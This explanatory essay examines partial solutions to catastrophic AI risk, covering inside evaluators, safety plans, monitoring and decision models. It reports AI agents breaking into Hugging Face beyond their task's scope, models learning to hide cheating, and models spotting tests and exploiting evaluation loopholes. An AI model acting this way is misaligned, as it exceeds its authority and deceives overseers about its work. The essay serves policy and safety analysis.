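# What counts as a useful partial solution to catastrophic AI risk

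## What a partial solution is and what a complete plan would need

A partial solution to catastrophic AI risk is a technical or policy step that lowers the chance of AI causing a disaster, or prepares for a later reduction, without claiming to eliminate that chance. The idea matters because nobody has a widely accepted plan for building AI far more capable than people without risking a disaster, while companies, governments and researchers have to decide now which lesser steps to fund, staff or write into law. They disagree about those steps, and much of the disagreement is about what "useful" should mean.

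One such step is to place outside evaluators inside an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill in the US Congress would require government evaluators inside AI companies.

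Evaluators working inside AI companies would probably see new models earlier than outsiders do now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, notes that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff, and that no other company disclosed even that much about timing. An evaluator inside the company could examine a model before staff began using it. But the index also notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisory group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes. An evaluator who finds something alarming may change nothing if they can only write a memo, but may change a great deal if the memo goes to a regulator with the power to block a release. The evaluators' value therefore depends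 on what else is in place, and judging it requires knowing what harm they are meant to prevent and what full protection against that harm would include.

### The danger and the words for it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This definition excludes many real harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or software that discriminates. A measure can greatly reduce these harms without reducing catastrophic risk.

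People usually describe two broad routes to catastrophe. Someone may use AI to do deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon, or the AI itself may act against the wishes of the people running it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and classed the episode as a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task.

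That attack was not a catastrophe, but the amount of damage doesn't show whether a system is aligned. A system that follows its instructions faithfully can cause great harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none. Großmann therefore wants the intention fixed in advance. Otherwise almost any bad result could be called "unintended" afterwards and counted as misalignment.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. Discussions of catastrophe focus mostly on superintelligence because people can usually check the work of a system weaker than themselves and correct its mistakes, but it is unclear how they would do so with a much stronger one. Many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors.

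### What a complete plan would contain

A complete plan is a set of steps that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level and keep it there, with reasons to think each step can be done. It needs at least four things.

The most obvious thing a plan could include is a technical method for building or using superintelligence without disaster. A plan might also do without superintelligence. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an essay on what success would look like, treats avoiding the problem as a legitimate route, provided that people either keep superintelligent agents from ever being built or deal with the problem later. The world is already "avoiding" the problem in the sense that it has not yet built any such agents.

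A method also needs evidence that it works before anyone relies on it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026) in an interview that the alignment plans of AI companies might well succeed, but that there isn't compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Humans supply the corrections below human level, but above it the models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, so good behaviour below that level is limited evidence of good behaviour above it. A developer that relies on a plan without being able to know whether it will work is gambling, even if the plan succeeds.

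Someone must then be willing to use the method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the technical problem since well before the current generation of AI, wrote of its own research in *MIRI's approach* that a correct design achieves nothing if developers build something else. Safety takes time and money, and developers may not keep commitments they made long before they had to spend either. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and some cite what competitors might do.

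Finally, the plan needs a way to stop those who will not use the method. If ten developers are careful and an eleventh builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, the ten developers' care may make little difference. The public calls for a slowdown in 2026 are least developed on this point. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under the same verifiable terms. No company committed to pausing first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger the pause, what would lift it or who would decide.

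A partial solution supplies all or part of one of these four things, or makes one easier to get. Outside evaluators mostly supply evidence. They may also help with stopping others, since a verifiable pause needs someone to verify it. They don't directly contribute to a technical method.

Three other kinds of proposal look similar and call for different questions.

A plan can be complete even if it will probably not happen, because completeness depends on what the plan covers, not on its odds. Suppose each of the four components independently had a 60 percent chance of being ready in time. All four would be ready only about 13 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but the plan would still be complete. A worldwide, enforced ban on superintelligence is an example of a complete plan with low odds. A national ban would be partial, however drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative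 Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would shut down companies that break it and imprison individual developers for up to 20 years, but an American law does not by itself stop a laboratory in another country.

A research agenda names questions and gives reasons to think that the answers would help. Since the answers aren't known yet, nobody can say how far they would lower the risk. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) contains both agendas and measures. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. One agenda he sets out is to understand much better how and when models come to scheme, which means to pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. He also proposes a measure, which is for every AI company to give a full team the job of monitoring its internal agents, partly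 with probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal state for signs of bad behaviour. A simple probe takes one multiplication of two vectors, so a company could run thousands at once with almost no extra computation. A company could start this monitoring immediately and find out how often it works.

A statement of principles commits its author to an attitude. Altman's reply to Amodei contained both a measure and a principle. He promised evaluators, which is a measure because outsiders can check whether he keeps the promise. He also said that no American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", a principle that it is hard to imagine any decision plainly violating. Calls for a pause that specify neither a trigger nor a judge are closer to the principle, though further negotiation could turn them into something a company might have to obey.

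### An early statement of the idea

K. Eric Drexler made the case for partial measures in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, an April 2015 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler (2015) wrote that AI might reach the threshold of rapid self-improvement before anyone was ready to manage superintelligent agents. It could then become critically important to have methods that reduce the risk until more comprehensive solutions are understood and ready for use. If those methods also contribute to the comprehensive solutions, he wrote, "so much the better."

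Under this statement, a measure must reduce risk in the meantime and should, if possible, also help with what comes after. Drexler deliberately assumed bad circumstances in which self-improving AI has arrived, its workings are opaque, the pressure to exploit it is too strong to resist, and no adequate solution is ready. He was asking what is still worth doing without a complete plan.

Drexler's own answer was a procedure he called intelligence distillation. Developers would start with an AI system that can improve other AI systems and ask it for the smallest successor that can still learn and improve, rather than for a smarter one. Size here means description length, roughly the number of bits it takes to write the system down. Facts about the world take up more bits than the ability to learn, so shrinking the system removes vocabulary, history and geography. It also removes any plan directed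 at the outside world, since such a plan has to contain specifics. The developers then teach the nearly empty learner a single field and record everything they put in. They can restart it from a saved copy after each task so that it retains nothing from earlier tasks. Several of these specialists together might design a hypersonic aircraft without knowing anything about politics.

Of the four components, this proposal supplies little more than part of a technical method. It does nothing about competitors, who Drexler assumes will go on exploiting superintelligence. It also assumes that the capacity for self-improvement appears before dangerous agency does, or that developers can go back to an early, harmless version and rebuild from there. Drexler admits that it may be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from scraps of everyday knowledge, and that safe components can combine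 into a risky whole. AI development has also taken a different path from the one he sketched, since today's language models begin by learning from enormous quantities of text about the world. These limits don't make the proposal a poor partial measure by Drexler's own standard, because he offered it as something to have available while better solutions were on the way. It could serve that purpose in some circumstances and fail in others.

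### Who says that no plan exists

In January 2025, Hobbhahn thought an AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027, and argued that even readers who gave this only a 10 percent chance should want a plan for it. He imagined a company that expected to build such an AI by 2027 and offered to carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He found no public document that would serve as such a plan. He considered the safety frameworks that companies had published a real step forward, but still not nearly detailed enough for governments, academics and civil society to criticise.

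His own reply starts from two minimum conditions. The first is that companies protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, to a high standard by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise a thief could take the model, or the model could copy itself out, and safeguards at the company would no longer matter much. The second is that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research, say tenfold, is not scheming successfully. Most of the post lists ways to meet the second condition, such as keeping models reasoning in text that people can read, monitoring that text and the model's actions, and designing procedures that stay safe even if the model is working against them.

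Hobbhahn says this plan is nowhere near sufficient and compares it to a proposal that a car should at least have brakes. It assumes that nobody will stop racing, that company leaders can be trusted to spend their first powerful AI on safety research, and that no war or sabotage intervenes. It therefore relies on hope for two of the four components, willing actors and a way to stop unwilling ones, apart from what security against theft can do.

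Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, addressed the technical method itself in a statement on 9 September 2026. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...", and that it was not clearly on track to get one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In a further post, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (Hindustan Times, *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*). The probability is a personal judgement and should be weighed as one. His report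 that the plan is missing is better evidence, since he is in a position to know and his employer has little to gain from his saying it.

The existential-safety category of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades companies on whether they have published a credible and detailed strategy against catastrophic risk, and on their internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the remaining six companies an F. (The institute's summary says that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade in its table is a D+.) The reviewers judged that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored higher than the others mainly because of their research record. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

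The index's grades rely largely on public material, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor strategy. Four of the nine companies did not return its questionnaire, so an F for DeepSeek or Mistral may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators within a category as they saw fit, so each grade combines several different judgements. The doubt about disclosure matters less for Anthropic, because Hubinger's account from inside the company supports its grade.

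These critics do not all want the same remedy. A company could answer Hobbhahn by publishing a long and careful document, which might also raise its grade in the index. That would not answer Hubinger, who says knowledge is missing, because the company would have to acquire that knowledge before it could publish it.

### Whether a plan exists already, or ever could

Other people hold that a workable plan is available and that governments lack the will to adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described one to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), called "Plan A", which would make AI development slower and more transparent for roughly a decade. MIRI's version, as Großmann quotes it, is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. The disagreement with Hubinger is smaller than it looks, because both proposals are meant to provide time to find the technical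 method, and neither claims to have it already. Their supporters also believe that, with enough restraint in place, the method could be found later without a disaster in the meantime. Whether such a proposal is complete therefore depends on whether it would provide enough time and, if it did not, whether the restraint would hold.

Some researchers reject the demand for a plan. They would forecast capabilities and risks some distance ahead, work out how to deal with them, and then repeat the process, expecting surprises each time. Plenty of successful research works this way. Their critics reply that large and important projects usually have a roadmap, at least so that others can check it for gaps, and that a company without one should tell its leadership that it has none. The disagreement seems to depend on whether researchers will notice mistakes early enough to correct them. When they can,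 iteration is sensible and a detailed plan would soon be out of date. Irving's worry about the passage beyond human level is a reason to think that at some point they may not notice mistakes in time.

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, goes further in a November 2026 paper and denies that alignment could ever be a complete solution. He argues, first, that alignment has no unique target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Second, even if someone specifies a target, no general procedure can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use. Third, a society full of aligned systems could still go badly wrong, because systems that each behave well can interact harmfully, through competition or feedback, in ways that no test of a single model would reveal.

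The claim about guarantees is based on results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of some common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. For sufficiently general systems, no method can do it in every case, however long it runs. Testing cannot provide a guarantee either, because a finite number of tests cannot cover an unlimited range of inputs. Small failure rates also matter at large scale, because a system that goes wrong once in a million actions will do so about a thousand times in a billion. But the computer science results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. They rule out a universal certificate of alignment but leave open whether engineers could have good reason to trust a particular system in a restricted job.

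His argument about values is also weaker when applied to plans against catastrophe than to plans against other harms. People disagree deeply about what a good society looks like, but almost everyone agrees that an AI should not kill them. A plan against catastrophic risk can aim for the narrower goal of preventing that, and Großmann himself accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Loss of human control is harder to specify, so his objection applies more strongly there. His point about interacting systems seems the strongest of the three. It means that even a perfect technical method for single systems would be one component among several, as the list of four already implies, and that a plan has to keep the risk down as conditions change. Großmann still calls alignment work an important form of risk control, which in effect makes it a partial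 measure.

### Three ways to be useful

If no complete plan is at hand, a partial measure can still be useful in three ways.

A partial solution can lower the risk now. For example, better protection of model weights makes theft less likely as soon as it is in place, whatever researchers later discover about alignment.

A partial solution can make a later solution possible. Drexler expected interim measures to give people more time to study long-term control, and perhaps to let them use superintelligent problem-solving to work out how to manage superintelligence.

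A partial solution can also show what the problem is. Researchers build "model organisms", small artificial settings in which they can observe a real model becoming misaligned, much as biologists study fruit flies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* credits such work with many of the early demonstrations of misalignment. These experiments don't protect anyone directly, but they let researchers test whether a proposed remedy works.

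Evaluators inside an AI company could be useful in any of these ways, but each requires something different. To lower the risk now, they need the authority to stop a deployment, or influence over someone who has it. To make a later agreement on pacing possible, they need rival companies and foreign governments to trust their reports. To show what the problem is, they need the freedom to publish what they find.

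## Whether to propose measures before the risk is well understood

A government that puts evaluators inside AI companies has to tell them what to look for, and experts disagree about which failures matter most. It could write the instructions now and correct them later, or first fund research into how a catastrophe would happen. Most partial measures raise the same choice. Some people would propose remedies early and learn from the results, while others would start with diagnosis, which means establishing what the risk is, how likely it is and how it would happen.

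### The case for offering remedies early

Some supporters of technological progress, who call their position solutionism, argue for proposing remedies early. They ask AI optimists to admit that AI is dangerous and then look for ways to build it safely. They argue, partly on political grounds, that worried people will adopt whatever remedy is available, so if nobody proposes one that lets AI development continue, people will settle for one that stops it. Solutionists fear a repeat of nuclear power, where regulators approved so little that progress stalled for decades.

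Events in the United States in 2026 fit this premise fairly well. After the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, planned to meet one member of Congress but spoke to about six. They asked him "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?", according to a press account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a remedy in a book calling for a worldwide halt. The book persuaded Greg Casar of the danger, and he and Sanders later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence.

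Pandemic preparedness is a harder case for the premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt the predictions of extinction, describe it in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. If so, people adopt the available remedy only once they are frightened, and the main reason to write proposals in calm periods is to have them ready by then.

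A related premise is that people become passive when a problem has no apparent remedy. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argued in Time in 2024 that people had done little about the risk of extinction, perhaps because "there did not seem to be a solution". It considered the usual proposal, alignment, a poor one. Like Großmann, it raised the problem of conflicting values, and it also pointed out that alignment research was progressing more slowly than AI itself.

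The Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead. At least the United States and China would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. A company could still develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, which the Observatory gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

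The Observatory offers no evidence that the lack of a remedy causes the passivity, and governments stayed passive about pandemics despite having a long list of remedies. But the treaty is a good example of a proposal that can come before a diagnosis. Governments could sign it without knowing where the danger line is, because the institutes would have the job of finding it. However, governments could not apply the treaty well until the line was found. A risk of 0.002 percent a year means one loss of control in 50,000 years, and no current test comes close to establishing such a number for a new kind of system. Since the company has the burden of proof, a regulator without a good diagnosis would have to refuse permission. The treaty might then restrict AI far more than the Observatory expects.

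The best argument for early proposals may be that people learn what a problem is by trying to fix it. Engineers made cars and X-ray machines safer mainly by studying what went wrong, after many early X-ray technicians had lost hands to radiation damage. Anthropic learned about its own safety rules with less harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei reports that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95 percent of the compliance effort tends to go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest sources of risk aren't on the list. Anthropic might not have discovered this without writing the list.

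People can learn this way only if they survive the failures and can change the rules afterwards. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave few to apply the lesson. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, but Amodei points out that legislation is much harder to revise.

### The case for diagnosis first

A remedy for the wrong threat wastes effort and can make another threat worse. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, where they predict that people will remain in control of AI as they have of earlier technologies. One of their examples is nonproliferation, or limiting how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning the publication of model weights. If the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, having only a few developers helps because governments can watch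 them. If the danger is people using AI against each other, the same policy concentrates power and can leave defenders without good tools. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between nonproliferation and open release.

Someone who favours open access can accept this reasoning. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for giving many people access to advanced AI, but says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material extinction risk. His support for wide access therefore depends on an assessment of the risk that others dispute.

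Narayanan and Kapoor think research can narrow that dispute. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further observation could tell us whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled the question. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war mostly reflects uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet, so more measurement wouldn't help much. AI seems to resemble both cases. Researchers can find out whether a particular training method produces deceptive models, but they can't observe which methods companies will choose in 2030.

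Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how scientists settled an earlier question about extinction. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere dissipated it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. The article recommends the same kind of analysis for claims about AI, such as Amodei's warning in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

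This comparison supports both careful diagnosis and restraint in the meantime. The physicists could wait safely because the danger could come only from a test they controlled. AI companies continue to train and use more capable models while researchers investigate. To copy the physicists, the companies would have to stop until the researchers had an answer. The physicists also had a theory they could use to work out what to calculate, and AI researchers have nothing as good.

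In November 2026, two writers called more broadly in the Breakthrough Journal for people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit, and remedies to be more readily available.

The *Breakthrough Journal* article applies this approach to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and to hide it. The company then gave its agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, which is an enclosure meant to keep software away from outside systems. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. A company can fix each of these things without settling what AI systems "want".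 The article also criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study of extinction. RAND, a research organisation, concluded that there were too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone, but that an AI might plausibly do so by secretly making huge amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The article asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not make more warheads.

They are less convincing when they play down misalignment on the grounds that nobody has clear evidence of a dangerous case in a commercially released model with reasonable safeguards. Companies test models before releasing them, so dangerous behaviour should appear in testing first, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, from inside a test. Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty, since they expect a system to prove itself in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions,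 but these agents did their damage before reaching that stage.

Some researchers have started to set out the pathways in detail. Sean Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of the ways AI could cause disaster, which he and others built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Readers can put their own probability on each branch and see how much the total changes. The probabilities are still guesses, but two people who disagree can find out which guesses they disagree on.

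At some point more analysis stops being worth the delay. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) considers problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as misuse and malevolent rulers. He argues that research into which strategy to follow is useful while the choice is unclear, but that its value falls rapidly because people eventually have to pick a strategy and pursue it. He expects no meaningful progress on the problems themselves within ten years, because comparable philosophical problems have seen very little in 300 years. He favors pausing AI development, although he doubts that a pause is achievable and is not certain that it would help.

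Dickens's pessimism suits moral philosophy better than it suits questions researchers can test by experiment, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Choosing a strategy may also leave most people with nothing to do. One researcher replied to Dickens that they also wanted a global pause but had no idea what they personally could do to bring it about.

### Act now or wait a year

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice facing policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst for the risks that scientists understand least. Evidence about AI and cybersecurity is now robust, for example, but evidence about abilities that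 AI may gain later consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. They did not know whether the threat was real, but presumably thought the safeguards would be a small burden compared with the harm that could result from leaving them out.

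Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 100. A measure that costs 2 would halve that loss, saving 50 if the threat is real. The expected net benefit of acting now is therefore 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3.

The government could instead wait a year for decisive evidence and pay for the measure only if the threat is real. Let *h* be the chance that, if the threat is real, the harm arrives during that year. Waiting is then worth

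0.1 × (50(1 − *h*) − 2) = 4.8 − 5*h*.

This is more than 3 only if *h* is below 36 percent. Waiting saves an expected 1.8, because there is a 90 percent chance that the threat isn't real and the government never has to spend the 2. But waiting also risks losing the 50 that the measure would have saved, an expected loss of 5*h*, so it is better only when 5*h* is less than 1.8.

The example assumes that the measure works immediately and is equally good a year later, that the evidence is free and always decisive, and that the government cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that the government still pays the 2 if the harm has already arrived. Dropping that last assumption raises the limit only slightly, to 37.5 percent, and other changes matter more.

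| Change to the example | Waiting wins if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| The threat is real with probability 20% | 16% |
| The threat is real with probability 5% | 76% |
| The evidence is decisive only half the time, and otherwise the government buys the measure anyway | 18% |
| The government can recover half the cost by repealing the measure if the threat proves unreal | 18% |
| Research leads to a better measure that saves 70 instead of 50 | 54% |

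A year of research may well not resolve the uncertainty about the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected, which is a reason to act sooner. The best reason to wait is that a better measure may emerge, especially if a bad early law would be hard to replace. The case for waiting is much weaker if the early measure is easy to repeal.

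The 10 percent probability is the least certain number in the example. Hubinger gave a higher probability that AI will kill everyone within a decade. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports much lower estimates from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The estimated chance of AI killing about a billion people was less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, even though this would be a smaller disaster than extinction. If the government has to decide now, the measure breaks even at a probability of 4 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would save 0.25 on average and cost 2.

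Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that forecasts of AI extinction, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. Forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, the way insurers count past car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government needs more than a forecaster's guess to justify restricting people's freedom. These are good reasons not to base a policy on the example alone. But a government that refuses to estimate any probability still has to decide whether to act this year, and the example helps identify what would make waiting a mistake.

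### How Amodei changed his mind

In his June essay, Amodei explains why he moved from favouring evidence-gathering to favouring binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. It was less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would give legislators evidence they could later use to target risks more precisely.

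Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to justify stronger measures. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says proved frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. He wants compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as American aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

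In the terms of the example, Amodei now thinks that the threat is more likely to be real and that harm may come sooner. Both changes favour acting. He has also gained some of the benefit of waiting, because he has a better idea of what to test for than he did in 2024.

But Amodei's proposal covers more risks than his evidence does. Mythos is evidence of a danger in cybersecurity, while he believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not be far behind. So for loss of control, he is proposing a binding measure before the risk is well understood, which he was reluctant to do earlier. This may still be right, since an equally clear demonstration of loss of control might be the catastrophe itself. He remains cautious about the next step, writing that AI may eventually need rules more like those for nuclear material than those for aircraft,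 but that he does not want to design them yet.

Amodei also has a political reason to act now, because he sees a "window of opportunity" in which public concern has made policymakers unusually open to new rules. This reason is close to the solutionists' argument and would apply even if the evidence had not changed. His company's interests are another reason to check his account against evidence from other sources. The Decoder notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing the same month.

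### Measures that also produce evidence

Some measures can both improve understanding of a risk and help reduce it. The transparency laws that Anthropic supported were themselves measures, so supporting them was not simply a way of waiting. Evaluations and incident reports can also do both. When a test finds a dangerous ability, researchers learn something about the risk and a regulator has a reason to block the model. A report of an attack adds to what people know and lets other companies fix the same weakness.

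Whether reporting does either job depends on what companies have to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents, in place before the next major incident. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the European duty to report, and warns that events like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal as examples of the risk of underreporting.

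Narayanan and Kapoor stress uncertainty, but they want governments to adopt many measures now. They treat reducing uncertainty as a goal of policy and would judge any AI policy partly by the evidence it helps to gather. For instance, they want governments to fund research into how attackers use AI, because surprisingly little is known about it. Their general approach is resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that institutions will have to react quickly to unforeseeable effects rather than rely on prediction.

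Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. The first group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, such as by hiring technical experts into government and requiring transparency from developers. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of harm. Only the fourth group, which includes open model releases, depends on their own view of what AI will be. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

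People who expect much more from AI reach a similar conclusion about government capacity. *Radical Optionality* sees a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but considers it deeply uncertain what AI will be able to do. It argues that society can't wait until such systems exist to start building the institutions to govern them, because governments need years to build those institutions.

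The remaining disagreement is mostly about expensive and restrictive measures. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on the disadvantages of such measures. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor object that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These objections apply much less to a reporting rule than to a ban. If the threat proves unreal, a government can repeal the rule without having lost much.

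Understanding the risk and acting to reduce it are harder to combine when the proposed measure is a pause in AI development. A pause would give researchers time to investigate and make it less likely that harm occurs before they finish, which would put them in a position similar to that of the physicists in 1942. But some of the evidence they need may come only from more capable systems, which nobody would be building during the pause.

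## How much one measure changes the total risk

In the example of a government deciding whether to wait a year, the measure was assumed to halve the loss. For a real measure, someone has to estimate its marginal risk reduction, which is how much it lowers the total probability of catastrophe, given everything else in place.

How much a measure reduces the total risk depends on what other safeguards are in place and where else a catastrophe could come from. Suppose better monitoring raises a company's chance of catching a dangerous AI agent from 50 to 60 percent. The total risk falls by less than ten percentage points, because in many cases something else would have stopped the agent anyway, and in others the catastrophe would have come from a different company. Similarly, a hospital benefits from a second emergency generator only when both the mains and the first generator fail. A measure's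 marginal risk reduction is the improvement it makes multiplied by the chance that the outcome depends on that improvement.

People who agree about the improvement a measure makes can disagree widely about the total risk, because they have different ideas of how the risk is structured. Some think humanity has several ways to survive and needs only one to work, while others think several things must all go right. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so figures for either view are illustrative unless someone offers them as estimates.

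### Several ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years of AI. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. Destruction here includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not a future in which AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their personal lives.

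Each story has its own difficulty. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban requires worldwide agreement, but each country and company would gain by continuing. Aligned goals are doubtful if AI systems compete with people for resources, or if people try to control AI systems that would rather be free. Oversight depends on things that can fail, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches.

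Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail, since any one of them is enough for survival. The chance of that is the product of the four failure probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the failure of the earlier stories, so the multiplication is valid even when the stories are not independent. For example, the probability for oversight is the chance that it fails in a world where extremely powerful AI already exists and has hostile goals.

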